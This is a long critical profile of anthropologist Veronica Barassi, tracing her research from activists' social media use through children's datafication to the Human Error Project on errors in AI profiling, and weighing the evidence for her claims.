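# Veronica Barassi: from media anthropology at Goldsmiths to AI research at the University of St. Gallen

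## Anthropology at Goldsmiths and research on activists' media, 2001 to 2015

Veronica Barassi is an Italian anthropologist who studies how people live with media and data technologies. She studied and taught at Goldsmiths, University of London, before becoming a full professor of media and communication studies at the University of St. Gallen in Switzerland in April 2020. She first researched political activists and their magazines, mailing lists and Facebook pages, and later the data that companies gather about children.

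Barassi trained in *ethnography*, which is research through long, close involvement with people in their own settings, and in *media anthropology*, the anthropological study of how people make, use and understand media. Her main subject later became *datafication* and *algorithmic profiling*. Datafication means turning everyday life into digital data that companies and public bodies can store, combine, sell and analyse. Algorithmic profiling is the automated use of such data to infer what a person is like or will do, often to make decisions about that person. Some of the activists she met around 2010 were already worried about companies mining their data.

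### Degrees and first posts

Barassi studied for her bachelor's degree in Anthropology and Communications at Goldsmiths from 2001 to 2004, according to *Appointment* (2020), the University of St. Gallen's notice of her professorship. She stayed for a research master's and then a doctorate in social anthropology, with a second supervisor from media studies. The Arts and Humanities Research Council (AHRC), a British public funder, paid her fees and living costs from 2006 to 2009, according to the list of awards in the University of St. Gallen's *Veronica Barassi*. She submitted her thesis in November 2009 and passed without corrections in January 2010, so sources give both years as the date of her doctorate.

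Barassi began teaching in the Anthropology Department before she finished her studies. From 2008 to 2011 she was an Associate Lecturer there, a title that in Britain usually means part-time or temporary teaching. Over the same period she was a research associate under the anthropologists David Graeber and Stephen Nugent and the media sociologist Nick Couldry. She also worked at the Goldsmiths Leverhulme Media Research Centre, led by James Curran and Natalie Fenton, and was a postdoctoral researcher at the Institute of Contemporary European Studies at Regent's University London from 2010 to 2012. Goldsmiths appointed her to a teaching post in media and communications in 2011, while she was still at Regent's.

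The names of her Goldsmiths posts vary between sources. British universities traditionally promote people from Lecturer to Senior Lecturer, then Reader, then Professor, while many other countries have Assistant, Associate and Full Professors. The University of St. Gallen translates her 2011 post, Lecturer, as Assistant Professor. It lists her as Associate Professor from 2018, which is the same post that appears as Senior Lecturer in the contributor note for her joint article with Mattoni and Kavada.

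### Between anthropology and media studies

Her doctoral supervisors were Mao Mollona in anthropology and Natalie Fenton in media and communications. In an interview with Response-ability.tech (2022), a podcast on social science and technology, Barassi recalled bringing back decent chapters and being told they were "not anthropological enough". She complained that anthropologists often avoid engaging with the theory of fields that do not share their approach, which she called "snobbism". She thinks this is because anthropology has few departments and posts, and people who have to find work in other departments guard their identity more closely. She advises students to read books from other fields anyway and to treat the reading as an anthropological experiment, a way of finding out what a society values.

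As a doctoral student, Barassi criticised both anthropologists and media scholars. Her paper *Mediated Resistance* (Barassi, 2009) opened with a 1984 Gary Larson cartoon in which "natives" rush to hide their media equipment as two anthropologists arrive. She argued that anthropologists had long overlooked media. Media scholars, she wrote, studied "alternative media", the small publications and websites that activists make in opposition to the mainstream press, but had little to offer on the activists themselves. She borrowed this point from the anthropologist Sherry Ortner, who had called studies of resistance "thin" because they leave out a group's internal politics and so romanticise the group.

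Graeber, who wrote on bureaucracy, value and anarchist politics, influenced her idea of the profession more than any other teacher. She told Response-ability.tech that he supervised her in the last year of her doctorate and that she was his teaching assistant for two years. His supervision may have been informal, because her thesis names Mollona and Fenton as supervisors and thanks Graeber for reading and commenting on it, calling him "more of a mentor and a friend" than a professor. She says she learned values from him above all. People across the political spectrum read his books, and she thinks anthropology should aim for that. She also credits him and others she met, such as Brian Morris, with her sense that she ought to speak in public. In a 2021 article she applied his theory of bureaucracy to the data economy.

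Tim Ingold, an anthropologist whom she has never met, also influenced her view of ethnography. He questioned what people mean when they promise "ethnographic interviews" in a funding application. Barassi says researchers in sociology, political science and media studies too often treat ethnography as a method for capturing the qualitative side of life. She sees it as "an analytical perspective" in which researchers find their question by spending time with people.

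In *Ethnography Beyond and Within Digital Structures and the Study of Social Media*, Barassi (2017) described an exchange from her fieldwork, which took place on an Italian collective's mailing list on 21 April 2011. A member called Franz, who was on Lampedusa organising solidarity with arriving refugees and migrants, asked how to share videos on Facebook so that people in Milan could watch. Others objected that Facebook was a corporate platform and would appropriate the copyright. Barassi remembered how often activists had raised similar worries and concluded that corporate ownership belonged at the centre of the research.

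She concedes that someone who directs an institute and has a family can no longer spend a year in the field. She says senior anthropologists instead apply an ethnographic perspective to everyday life. This is harder for outsiders to assess than a year of fieldwork, because it leaves no comparable record of dates, interviews and notes to check.

### A year with the Cuba Solidarity Campaign

Most scholars of protest and the internet were then writing about the global justice movements, which had developed alongside the web. Barassi wanted to study people who could remember campaigning without it. She chose the British labour movement, and within it the Cuba Solidarity Campaign, the oldest of the union-linked campaigns for international solidarity.

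A few people, mostly from the Labour Party, started the group in the late 1970s as the British Cuba Resource Centre, to share information about Cuba's socialist achievements and the economic blockade. Their newsletter later became the magazine *CubaSí*. After the Soviet bloc fell, almost the whole executive committee left. Those who remained relaunched the group as a campaign in 1992 and built ties with the big unions. By the time of the thesis, it had 4,000 individual members, 450 affiliated union branches and 28 local groups.

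Barassi worked at the campaign's small north London office daily for a year. She followed the organisers to union conferences and to Parliament, volunteered for them at the Glastonbury festival, and joined their work brigade at a camp 40 kilometres from Havana. She also read the newsletters and magazines back to 1981, and used the changing names of editors and contributors to find people who had since left. She recorded 37 interviews of about an hour each, with 23 men and 14 women, including all five of the campaign's staff. Only ten interviewees were under 30. She concentrated on life histories because she doubted that observation alone would show her how things had changed.

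Her access also caused difficulties. Some in the office thought that she worked a lot for the campaign, and others that she worked too little. She also helped to produce its articles, and admitted that she could therefore change what she was supposed to observe. To address this, she discussed her interpretations with the people concerned and built on their criticisms.

Her main conclusion was that the internet had become a channel for new ideas about what political action could be, but that scholars who look only for disruption will misread it, because much stayed the same. She wrote about the anxieties that the internet brought into everyday campaigning, the continuing importance of print, and younger activists who, unlike their elders, did not want a fixed political association. She developed the theme of online hopes and disappointments in an article on several solidarity campaigns, Barassi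 (2009), in *Mediating Political Action*.

Barassi and Fenton (2011) then took a more critical view of social media in *Alternative Media and Social Networking Sites*. Drawing on the fieldwork among British trade unionists, they argued that a medium built around self-centred participation can be more of a threat than an opportunity for a political group. They were responding to the sociologist Manuel Castells, who had argued that social networking sites give individuals a new creative autonomy. Their concern makes sense for an organisation like the Cuba campaign, which depends on presenting a united position, but it applies less obviously to a loose network that never had one.

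### Milan and the uses of Facebook

A small grant from the British Academy supported a comparative project on social media activism in Europe from 2010 to 2011. Barassi compared the Cuba Solidarity Campaign with the Corsari ("Pirates"), an autonomous collective in Milan, and a group of environmental activists in Spain.

Barassi was already describing these differences in a talk in October 2010, which the media scholar Axel Bruns (2010) took notes on in *Contextual Influences on Social Media Activists' Media Imaginaries*. She reported that the British campaigners used YouTube, Facebook and Twitter to repeat their key messages, and found it hard to keep track of readers' comments. The Corsari engaged in direct action and worried about the state. They removed name tags from photographs on Facebook and used anonymous email accounts where they could.

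Barassi followed the Corsari from July 2010 to July 2011. She made four two-week visits, observed their mailing lists and social media daily throughout, and held 25 interviews with members and allied groups. She and Emiliano Treré, a media scholar then in Mexico, combined this with a separate ethnography of the Anomalous Wave, the student movement that protested against the Berlusconi government's education cuts in 2008. That ethnography included five months of observation in Bologna, 17 individual interviews there, and group interviews with 21 activists from five other student groups.

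Barassi and Treré (2012), in *Does Web 3.0 come after Web 2.0?*, contrast this material with the popular idea that the web advances in stages, from reading pages (Web 1.0) to taking part through platforms such as Facebook (Web 2.0) and eventually to cooperating in producing new information (Web 3.0). The Italian students' use of the web did not fit these stages. In Udine they put information on Facebook but never proposed a discussion there. In Trieste they used it to count how many people said they would come to an event, then compared that figure with how many turned up. Activists called their blogs "boards" or "containers" and argued on mailing lists, which belong to the old web in the stage theory, although one art student in Milan said the mailing list "was already 2.0".

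They held back because left-wing groups in Italy were facing court actions and activists knew that companies profited from what they posted. Many relied on Autistici/Inventati, a volunteer technology collective founded in 2001, which ran more than 5,000 email addresses and over 700 mailing lists without asking users for personal data. But they feared that using only such services would leave them talking to themselves in an "online ghetto", so they kept Facebook and YouTube accounts to reach outsiders and limited what they disclosed there. Barassi and Treré explained this using the French theorist Michel de Certeau's distinction between strategies, which institutions use to shape the space others must move in, and tactics, which people without power use to turn that space to their own ends.

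The activists they quote about one-way Facebook pages and blogs all come from the student collectives, not from the Corsari. According to Bruns's notes, Barassi said in 2010 that the Corsari regarded interactivity as the most important element of Web 2.0. Both findings can be true of a varied movement, but they make it risky to generalize about how "Italian activists" use Facebook.

### What "digital capitalism" meant

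Barassi brought the three groups together in a book, *Activism on the Web* (2015). In its summary, she described activists' everyday internet use as largely a matter of negotiating with "digital capitalism". The term came from the communication scholar Dan Schiller, who used it to describe how governments and businesses had built the internet to serve commerce and remade the web as a consumer medium. Barassi found his version too monolithic because it left out how people experience and understand the system. She kept the term and used it to look for points where the culture built into the platforms conflicted with the culture of the groups.

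There were three such points. Platforms organise communication around individual profiles, while a movement needs a collective. Companies make money from users' data and unpaid contributions, including those of anti-capitalist campaigners. Platforms also reward speed.

The "struggles" of the book's subtitle are therefore mostly small, daily decisions about whether to open an account, what to post and which list to use for an argument. Javier, an environmental activist in Spain, told Barassi that social media were "privately owned spaces" that standardised people's profiles and turned relationships into commodities. In the same conversation, he argued for using them tactically to build relationships that escaped that logic. Political economists such as Christian Fuchs hold that the companies have a systematic advantage over users, but the activists Barassi studied thought this advantage was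 less certain.

A reader can accept everything Barassi reports and still side with Fuchs. Fieldwork can establish that activists believed they could adapt Facebook to their purposes, and what they did about it, but an ethnographer on a mailing list cannot see how much the company gained from them in the meantime.

### Speed and political discussion

Barassi set out her argument about speed in the book and in a 2015 chapter, *Social Media, Immediacy and the Time for Democracy* (Barassi, 2015). It reached further outside the field than her other arguments. She gave a talk on "Conflicting Temporalities" at the House of Commons, and Jenny Odell drew on her work in the bestseller *How to Do Nothing* (2019), according to Barassi's University of St. Gallen staff profile, *Veronica Barassi*.

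She argued that web technologies create an expectation of immediacy, that news, images and replies should circulate at once. Activists benefit because pictures of a protest spread very quickly and help strangers form networks of solidarity. But political discussion is slow, because people have to work out what they think, disagree and come back to the question. A group that is always posting and responding has less time for this.

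She took from the anthropology of time the idea that people produce time through what they do, so she did not think that technology simply imposes this pace. She called social media uses "temporalising practices". Activists sustain immediacy when they post at once, but they also resist it through other habits. The Italian students' use of mailing lists looks like an example of resistance, although Barassi and Treré attributed it to privacy rather than pace. Finding out whether groups deliberated less once they were on social media would require comparing their discussions before and after.

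### What a few cases can show

The students of Udine and Trieste are a good counterexample to the strict rule that interactive platforms make people interact, because the researchers also learned why the students behaved as they did. But a handful of groups is weak evidence of how common such behaviour is. Barassi and Treré acknowledged the main limitation, that these activists' tactics grew out of a political critique of neoliberalism that most Facebook users do not share. The Cuba campaign was narrow demographically, since Barassi described its world as largely white, middle-class, middle-aged and male.

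In the 2017 chapter, she defended the approach by arguing that the alternatives miss more. Counts of tweets do not show what taking part is like. She charged Castells and Paolo Gerbaudo with techno-determinism, the belief that technology by itself brings about social change, because they covered countries from Egypt to the United States without studying any one setting closely. The charge fits Castells better than Gerbaudo, who had argued against Castells that these movements do have leaders. She also accepted the determinists' point that the design and ownership of platforms matter.

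Later she helped to widen the range of cases. In *Movement Cultures and Media in Grassroots Politics*, Mattoni, Barassi and Kavada (2020) introduced a special issue that compared movements across countries, including the extreme-right groups CasaPound in Italy and Les Identitaires in France. They conceded that it is difficult to separate the long-term effects of a movement's culture from other influences on its use of media.

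### Seminars and scholarly networks

Barassi also worked with Alice Mattoni, a sociologist of social movements, on a seminar series about social movements and media technologies. Barassi held an award for the series from the Economic and Social Research Council (ESRC), a British public funder, for 2014 to 2016. The Centre for Global Media and Democracy at Goldsmiths organised the series with COSMOS, a centre for social movement studies in Florence. Barassi and Mattoni planned six two-day meetings and reported on the first three in REFRAME's *Social Movements and Media Technologies* (2016). Participants doubted that a crowd of individually visible activists online amounts to a movement, and asked for research that serves movements instead of just describing them.

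In December 2015, the SoME Seminar Series held a meeting on the gap between theory and activist practice. The programme, *The Activist, the Academic and Digital Media*, lists Barassi, Anastasia Kavada and Gholam Khiabany as chairs of panels of academics and campaigners. The series ran past its planned end. Its last meeting, which the organisers announced in PERC's *Dark Futures?*, took place at Goldsmiths in March 2017 and dealt with right-wing populism and "post-truth" politics.

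Members of the European Communication Research and Education Association (ECREA) elected Barassi vice-chair of its digital culture section in 2012. From 2013 to 2020 she coordinated the online seminars of the Media Anthropology Network, part of the European Association of Social Anthropologists (EASA). John Postill had launched the network in 2005, when media anthropology was still "a very small niche", as Barassi later told Response-ability.tech.

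## Children's data and the idea of the datafied citizen, 2016 to 2021

Barassi began writing about children while she was still running the seminar series on social movements. In *My child is an anarchist, a feminist, a communist* (Barassi, 2016), a post for the London School of Economics, she argued that data about children's lives raise questions about "digital citizenship" as well as identity and privacy. The activists she had studied could argue about what to put on Facebook, whereas adults created records about children, sometimes before the children were born.

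Barassi had noticed that she and other parents, including her friends, were recording medical details in mobile apps and posting photographs of their children. She wrote about this in her later book, which the anthropology blog antropologi.info quotes in *Pregnancy and baby apps, smart home devices*. She wondered what data companies were collecting and whether they profiled children before birth. She also disliked that the debate was mostly about "sharenting", parents' habit of sharing information about their children on social media. She told Response-ability.tech that this blamed parents for a tiny part of the data collection.

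### Ten pregnancy apps

At the end of 2015 Barassi was waiting for ethical clearance to work with families, so she started with pregnancy apps, which she could study from a desk. These apps let users follow a pregnancy week by week, and many include a diary, a weight log and a counter for the baby's kicks. Barassi (2017) published the results in *BabyVeillance?*.

Barassi looked for the pregnancy apps that British and American users had reviewed most, using two app analytics tools because such tools often contradict each other. She counted ten apps, although her list has twelve entries, apparently because two of the apps came in two versions. For each app she looked up the developers, owners and advertisers, and read the promotional text and the data policy. She also spent six months on users' reviews and analysed 3,570 of them, about 2 percent of the roughly 177,000 that the apps had at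 the time. She used those that the review site ranked as most recent or most useful, so they are not a random sample.

The apps had less in common than Barassi expected from the existing research. Johnson & Johnson owned BabyCenter, which also ran websites and forums. Ovia came from a start-up, and one of its founders had written an algorithm to monitor ovulation while trying to get pregnant. Barassi used these differences to criticise scholars who treated pregnancy apps as a single kind of surveillance technology.

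The data policies were more alike. Most of the companies told users they would pass identifying information to "partners" or "contractors", but did not say who or how many these were. BabyBump's developer promised not to rent or sell such information without express consent. Barassi could not tell how users gave that consent, and assumed they did so by accepting the terms. BabyCentre's opt-out link took her to a page run by Adobe. The button there worked for one browser on one computer, and only until the user deleted the cookies. She found no instructions for opting out of tracking in the app.

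BabyCentre also said that it did not knowingly collect identifiable information from children under 13 but might collect information about children from their parents, so its protection for children did not cover what a mother typed about her baby.

Barassi called this "coerced digital participation", meaning that people have to hand over data to take part in ordinary life. The phrase is strong for an app that nobody has to download, and some reviewers found ways around the problem. One British user recommended an app but told others to register with a fake email address. Others had less control; an American user who had miscarried months earlier was still getting updates on the baby's growth, despite clicking the unsubscribe links several times.

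Users could also be very attached to the data. In *Tech Companies Are Profiling Us From Before Birth*, an adapted extract from her book, Barassi recalls a March 2016 update that wiped many users' records from one app. One user who lost her kick counts ended her comment with "Shame on you!" Barassi objects to calling this an obsession with data, because the records stood for a relationship.

She acknowledged that she could learn nothing about the reviewers' lives or beliefs from their online comments. She also wrote that nobody could yet know whether the data about unborn children would disappear or end up in their digital profiles.

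### Parents in London and Los Angeles

The app study was the first stage of Child | Data | Citizen, a three-year project on families in London and Los Angeles. According to the British Academy's case study, *Critical questions about "dystopian futures" being built into data protection laws*, the Academy awarded Barassi a Mid-Career Fellowship of £90,978.40 for January 2018 to June 2019. She was already interviewing parents in 2016, so the fellowship covered only the later part of the work. She divided her time between the UK and the US and gave talks at Stanford, the University of Southern California, UCLA and UC Irvine.

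*Child Data Citizen* (Barassi, 2020), the book that came out of the project, draws on fifty in-depth interviews with parents, according to its summary. The parents had children aged up to 13, an age range Barassi chose because of the US Children's Online Privacy Protection Act. She also followed what eight families posted about their children on social media over eight months, and spent two years tracing the data her own family produced. She studied four social media platforms, ten health-tracking apps, four educational platforms and four home hubs (voice-controlled devices that answer questions and run household appliances), reading privacy policies and patent applications and looking at how the companies made money.

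Some parents liked tracking. Katie (all the names are fictional), who had a teenager and a six-month-old, told Barassi that it was key to the "running of her family life". Others found it too much work. Barassi noticed a sharper difference between richer and poorer families. Mike in Los Angeles and Dan in London, both well educated and on high incomes, described a gradual change over about ten years. For Mariana, a Mexican cleaner in Los Angeles with four children, the change was sudden. She had managed without email or a smartphone until 2017, when her youngest children's school moved homework and messages to an online platform. Mike felt he had nothing to hide, whereas Mariana found "the data out there" frightening.

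Barassi concluded that social inequality fundamentally shapes how families experience datafication. This is plausible, but the four parents she describes in the extract differ in other ways. Dan had worked in information technology for advertising. Mariana and Alexandra, the two parents on low incomes, were both immigrants, so migration may explain some of the contrast.

Barassi's idea of coercion applies best to schools. In *Datafication, Algorithmic Inaccuracies, and the Profiling of Future Citizens*, a 2018 keynote lecture at the University of California, Los Angeles, she described Ana, a mother who was delighted with the app her son's school used to report absences and performance. When Barassi asked whether she had read the terms, Ana laughed, said "of course not", and asked what choice she would have had. Jay, a school trustee, worried about pupils' data but said the school had to choose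 software by quality and price. Liz and her husband, in London, kept their daughters off social media and were among the few parents who refused to let the audience take photographs at the school play.

Data protection law relies heavily on parental consent, but most of the parents Barassi interviewed did not read terms and conditions. She did not always read them herself. At an indoor play area in Los Angeles in 2017, an employee asked for her children's names and dates of birth and the family's address. When Barassi asked to opt out, the employee told her she could do so only by not buying a ticket. Her daughter had already taken her shoes off, so Barassi gave the details. On another evening she clicked on an article on an Italian magazine's website and counted 439 privacy policies that she would have to read to know where the data from that click went.

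She also found that parents often did not use the technologies as the designers intended. Some were careless about what they entered, and others misled the companies on purpose, using tactics like those she and Treré had described among Italian activists. The records she saw being made were messy and contradictory, so she doubted the picture of a "datafied child" whom companies can measure and calculate.

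### From data traces to decisions

Barassi uses the term *datafied citizen* for a person whose public identity and access to rights depend on what others infer from data traces. Data traces are the records that people leave, or others leave about them, when using digital services. In her account, companies and public bodies collect these traces, combine them into a single profile, infer something about the person from it, and make decisions based on that inference.

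In the keynote she cited a 2014 report by the Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer protection agency, on data brokers, which are companies that gather and sell personal data. The brokers had a category called "Diabetes Interest", which a maker of sugar-free food could use to offer discounts and an insurer could use to classify someone as a higher risk. The Commission described these people as consumers. Barassi objected that the brokers also held voter registrations, so citizens' rights were at stake too. She developed the point in *Datafied Citizens in the Age of Coerced Digital Participation* (Barassi, 2019), where she argued that private and public bodies together profile people as consumers and citizens at once.

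She contrasts the datafied citizen with the *digital citizen*, a figure she takes from the scholars Engin Isin and Evelyn Ruppert. Digital citizens, such as the activists in Milan, use online technologies to present themselves in public and to claim rights. Datafied citizens have to contend with accounts of them that other people produce and that they may never see. One person can be both, but a baby can only be a datafied citizen, which is why children were such a useful case for her. She told Response-ability.tech that the anthropology of personhood, which studies what different societies take a person to be, was one of the theories that inspired her concept of the datafied citizen.

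In *The Datafied Citizen and AI Error*, Barassi explains how data can affect rights using the term *ius algorithmi*, the law of algorithms, which she borrows from the media scholar John Cheney-Lippold. States traditionally grant citizenship by place of birth (*ius soli*) or by descent (*ius sanguinis*). Under *ius algorithmi*, a person's recorded behaviour determines which rights that person can use, although it does not grant formal citizenship.

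Her example is a Palestinian student at Harvard whom the United States refused to admit because of his friends' posts on social media, which it took as evidence about him. His own posts were not the problem, so being careful about how he presented himself online would not have protected him.

The case is a good example of how other people's data can count against someone, but a weaker one of *ius algorithmi*, because Barassi does not say whether software or an official found and judged the posts. The case also does not involve a profile that a company had built up since childhood. Nationality still mattered a great deal, because the United States cannot lawfully turn away its own citizens. The posts could keep the student out only because he was a foreigner.

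### The evidence for lifelong profiles

Barassi documented the beginning of this process in detail, recording what parents entered, what the companies' policies allowed and how families felt about it. But a company's policies show only what it allows itself to do, and its patent applications show only what it might like to do. To know that a company had kept a child's records together for years, or that an employer or insurer had later used them, she would have needed access to the companies' systems or a case in which someone was harmed as a result.

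She admitted this in the 2018 keynote, where she asked what kind of knowledge anyone could produce from such inaccurate traces and said that "so far we don't know the answer". She was similarly careful in the book extract, writing that companies such as Google and Amazon "have the potential" to store many kinds of traces under one profile.

Publicity for the project made bolder claims. According to the book's summary, Barassi describes how children's information is "aggregated into unique profiles that can follow them across a lifetime", and antropologi.info repeated this almost word for word. The British Academy went further and listed as a main finding that datafication is already affecting children's right to non-discrimination, a claim that fifty interviews with parents cannot establish.

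Early reviewers do not seem to have pressed her on it. *First review on Science !* (Barassi, 2021) quotes the media scholar Kate Eichhorn, who called the book a "timely wake-up call" in the journal *Science*. The reviewer at antropologi.info also admired the work and complained only that the project's website had no practical advice on privacy tools.

Technical studies provide better evidence. Barassi cited a 2019 *British Medical Journal* study which found that 19 of 24 mobile health apps shared user data with parent companies and service providers. Those companies could pass the data on to 216 other organisations, including a consumer credit reporting agency. Only three of the 216 were in the health sector.

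*Extraction-by-design* (Pybus, Matheson and Lachmansingh, 2026) is closer to Barassi's own subject. It reports an audit of 14 widely downloaded baby-tracking apps for Android phones in Europe and the UK. The researchers used two AI models to help them read each app's manifest, a file in which developers declare what data the app can reach and which outside services it uses, and checked the results against the code. They then compared the files with what the companies told parents. They concluded that all 14 apps shared data with third parties. For eight of the apps, the companies' privacy labels or policies did not match the code.

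The audit also provides some evidence on whether companies can combine records. Android phones have an advertising identifier, a code that lets advertisers recognise the same device in different apps. Pybus and colleagues found that ten of the apps switched it on automatically, although elsewhere in the article they write that all 14 did. BabyCentre and What to Expect, which had different owners when Barassi studied them, now belong to the same group. Their policies allow them to share health information within the group and to sell it to advertisers. The details they may share include a mother's due date. Barassi had written in 2017 that nobody could know whether such data would be combined, but these companies' policies now permit it.

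That supports the first half of her argument quite strongly. It supports the second half less, because Pybus and colleagues examined the apps' code but did not observe what data left the phone. For instance, they found labels such as "miscarriage" and "stillbirth" in the code of What to Expect, but could not tell whether anyone outside the company received them. They also acknowledged that it is much less clear what happens when companies resell health data. The advertising identifier belongs to a parent's phone, and the parent can reset it, so a company would need something more lasting, such as a name and date of birth, to follow a child into adulthood. Many of these apps ask for such details, but the audit did not trace any child's record over time.

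Barassi's best-known anecdote also relies on an assumption. She has often said that Google knew about her second pregnancy before her family did. She was three weeks pregnant and on holiday, and had searched for advice on hot tubs, cramps and flying. Google had the searches, and she knew from BabyCenter's policy that it shared data with advertisers. It is reasonable to assume, but not certain, that at least one of these companies had inferred she was pregnant.

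### The TED talk and the Italian book

Barassi had not tried very hard to reach a general audience before. She told Response-ability.tech that her work on time was "very theoretical" and that nobody really wanted to read it. She felt a responsibility to speak up about children's data because she had a question that few people outside the field of children's rights had considered. She spoke to an audience of 5,000 at TEDxMileHigh in Denver, in a talk that the British Academy dates to 2020. The talk had passed two million views by the time she wrote her biography for the project's website. She conceded that nobody can fit years of ethnography into ten minutes without losing something, but she thinks a researcher can do both kinds of work.

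The American book appeared in December 2020, several months after she moved to St. Gallen. *I Figli dell'Algoritmo* ("The Children of the Algorithm") followed in 2021 from the press of LUISS, a university in Rome. It was a new book in Italian, not a translation. She still had interviews and ideas left over from the first book, and the pandemic had changed the situation she was writing about. Schools had quickly moved online, and after five years of research on children's data she had to create a Google Classroom account for her own daughter. Universities were using programs such as Proctorio, which analysed students' faces to catch cheating in exams. She also wrote more about the categories that profiling relies on, drawing on the anthropologist Mary Douglas. By then she was asking whether the profiles were accurate at all, which became her next project.

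### Evidence for the UK's children's code

Barassi wanted the research to lead to legal change, and in September 2018 she had a chance to influence new rules. The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), Britain's data protection regulator, had asked for evidence as it prepared the Age Appropriate Design Code, which sets standards for online services that children are likely to use. Barassi sent a report, which she describes in *Home Life Data and Children's Privacy* (2018). Gus Hosein of Privacy International co-signed the report, and Jeff Chester of the Center for Digital Democracy supported it.

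Barassi focused on smart speakers and other home technology that companies sell to adults. Regulators had looked at toys for children, but children also talk to the speaker in the kitchen. Data protection law deals with personal data, which belong to an individual, whereas these devices collect information about children, parents and the household that is hard to separate. Barassi proposed the term *home life data* for this mix. She asked the ICO to review the effects on children's privacy and, in the introduction to the report, which the privacy blog PogoWasRight reproduced as *'Home Life Data' and Children's Privacy*, to include home automation in the code.

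The finished code does cover home hubs. In *Connected toys and devices*, the ICO tells companies to expect several people, including children and visitors, to use the same household speaker. The default service must be suitable for all children, and regular users should be able to have separate profiles. Devices must also show clearly when they are listening, and must not collect personal data while they wait for a command. Another standard requires companies to switch off most profiling of children by default.

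Barassi got part of what she wanted, but it is difficult to say how much she influenced the outcome. The ICO published 85 responses to its call for evidence, according to the law firm Wiggin (2018). The ICO's *Responses to the call for evidence on the Age Appropriate Design Code* has an entry for the Center for Digital Democracy but none for Barassi, Goldsmiths or Privacy International. Her report could be one of several that the regulator attributed only to an academic or "a Researcher". In its impact assessment, the ICO explained the standard on connected devices by discussing toys with cameras and microphones, and it cited figures from the toy industry and a market research firm.

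The standard on connected devices also leaves out Barassi's most original point, that much of what a smart speaker picks up at home is about the whole family. Separate user profiles may help a company treat a child differently from an adult, but only if the company can sort the data by person.

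## The move to St. Gallen and research on AI errors, 2020 to 2024

Barassi became Full Professor of Media and Communication Studies at the University of St. Gallen on 1 April 2020. In its notice of the appointment, the university listed two research subjects: the misconceptions and inaccuracies of algorithms, and people's relations with machines such as voice assistants. The first became the Human Error Project, which she launched the same year.

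The project came out of her work on children's data. She wrote in *The Datafied Citizen and AI Error* that companies might well track people from before birth and join up their records, but that this did not make the profiles "accurate, explainable or fair". She wanted research into how profiles go wrong, and a public debate about whether it is right to profile people with AI at all. Better data would not settle the second question, because it could be wrong for an insurer to hold even a perfectly accurate profile of a child.

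### The Human Error Project

Organisations often adopt algorithmic profiling to avoid human error. In The Human Error Project's *Aim, Questions and Visions*, Barassi and her colleagues instead use "the human error of AI" as an umbrella term for bias, inaccuracy and unaccountability in systems that profile people. Bias arises because the people who build a system bring their own culture and beliefs to it. Inaccuracy arises because the data come from everyday life, which is messy and contradictory, and are taken out of context. They call the systems unaccountable because nobody can explain or verify a prediction, so the person concerned cannot challenge it.

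The three problems do not always occur together. A lender's model might predict missed payments very well but be impossible to explain, while a points table that anyone can read might be badly wrong. Grouping them makes sense to someone who has been refused a loan and cannot tell which problem is to blame. But it also makes the team's main claim, that AI systems are "often (if not always) somehow fallacious in reading humans", hard to test, because an accurate system can still count as fallacious if it has one of the other two problems. The team limits the claim to profiling and accepts that AI can help with issues such as disease and climate change.

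An early biography of Barassi gives the project's subtitle as "AI, Human Nature, and the Conflict over Algorithmic Profiling". "Human Nature" later became "Human Rights", but she remained interested in human nature. She opened a post for the London School of Economics with the anthropologist Marshall Sahlins's view that Western civilisation rested on a "perverse and mistaken idea of human nature". She also asked whether anyone would teach machines the Melanesian idea of the "dividual", which the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern used to show that the concept of a person varies between cultures.

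The university's Basic Research Fund paid for Barassi's own part of the project, a two-year study of conflicts over profiling in Europe. Of her two postdoctoral researchers, Antje Scharenberg studied how profiling affects people's ability to act for themselves, and Philip Di Salvo studied journalists who cover AI errors. Marie Poux-Berthe wrote her doctorate on AI and old age. Rahi Patra first planned to write hers on health surveillance and later worked on the surveillance of Dalits, the people at the bottom of India's caste system.

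They chose three groups to study: journalists and the media, civil society organisations, and "critical tech entrepreneurs". They planned to conduct 100 in-depth interviews, map the organisations involved and closely analyse the language of the debate. The third group is odd, since entrepreneurs who already criticise the industry may have little in common with the firms that sell most profiling software. The University of St. Gallen calls this part of the work simply "businesses" on its project page, *Human Error Project*.

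### What newspapers wrote about AI errors

The team published its first report, on news coverage, in December 2022. Barassi explains in *AI Errors* that they analysed 520 articles from 15 general-interest newspapers in Britain, France and Germany between February 2020 and February 2022. They chose these countries for the size of their economies and because the team could read the languages. Half of the report deals with technologies that recognise faces, speech and emotions, and the other half covers the effects of errors in employment, policing, health and social media censorship.

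Patra writes in *Reporting AI Errors* that journalists repeatedly asked whether a machine can grasp the variety of human experience. They compared AI errors with human errors and stressed the need for human oversight. But they also wrote about AI with awe and fear, which Patra thinks crowded out more serious discussion of inequality and human rights. The team presented the analysis at a conference in Lyon in July 2023 and then submitted it to a journal. Barassi and Patra (2022) had already connected the limits of the European media debate with bias in science in *AI Errors in Health*.

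News coverage shows how people discuss errors, not how often errors occur. A wrongful arrest makes the news, but an applicant whom software ranked too low may never find out. The team also chose articles about errors, so the sample cannot show how much reporting on AI leaves them out.

Collections of incidents have a similar limitation. *The Mechanisms of AI Harm*, from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, draws on a database that has gathered more than 1,200 cases of harm or near misses since November 2020. These cases are useful for studying how harm happens, but calculating an error rate would also require knowing how many times people used the systems without incident.

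Patra gives an example of why a low error rate can still matter. If a system that is 97 percent accurate profiles one million people, it misjudges 30,000 of them.

Average accuracy does not show how errors are distributed. Suppose a system makes 30,000 errors in judging a million people, 900,000 of whom belong to a majority group. If it is wrong about 2 percent of the majority, or 18,000 people, the other 12,000 errors fall on the minority of 100,000, and it is wrong about 12 percent of them. The system is still 97 percent accurate overall, but it is six times as likely to misjudge someone in the minority. Whether an institution should use it also depends on the alternative, since the officials it replaces might have made more mistakes, or made them about the same people.

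### Campaigners and entrepreneurs

The team's second report studied organisations that campaign on digital rights, so Barassi was again studying activists. In *Civil Society's Struggle Against Algorithmic Injustice in Europe*, Scharenberg (2024) introduces the report, which she wrote with Barassi and Di Salvo. The three mapped the main organisations in Europe and asked campaigners how they understood AI errors and what they thought could be done about them.

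They found that it is difficult to hold the users and makers of these systems to account. Campaigners have to deal with the technology, the politics and the way people talk about AI. Some had succeeded, though, and the authors use those cases to argue that resistance is possible. The findings are good evidence of the obstacles campaigners face, but weaker evidence about the errors themselves, because organisations like these mostly see cases that somebody has noticed and complained about.

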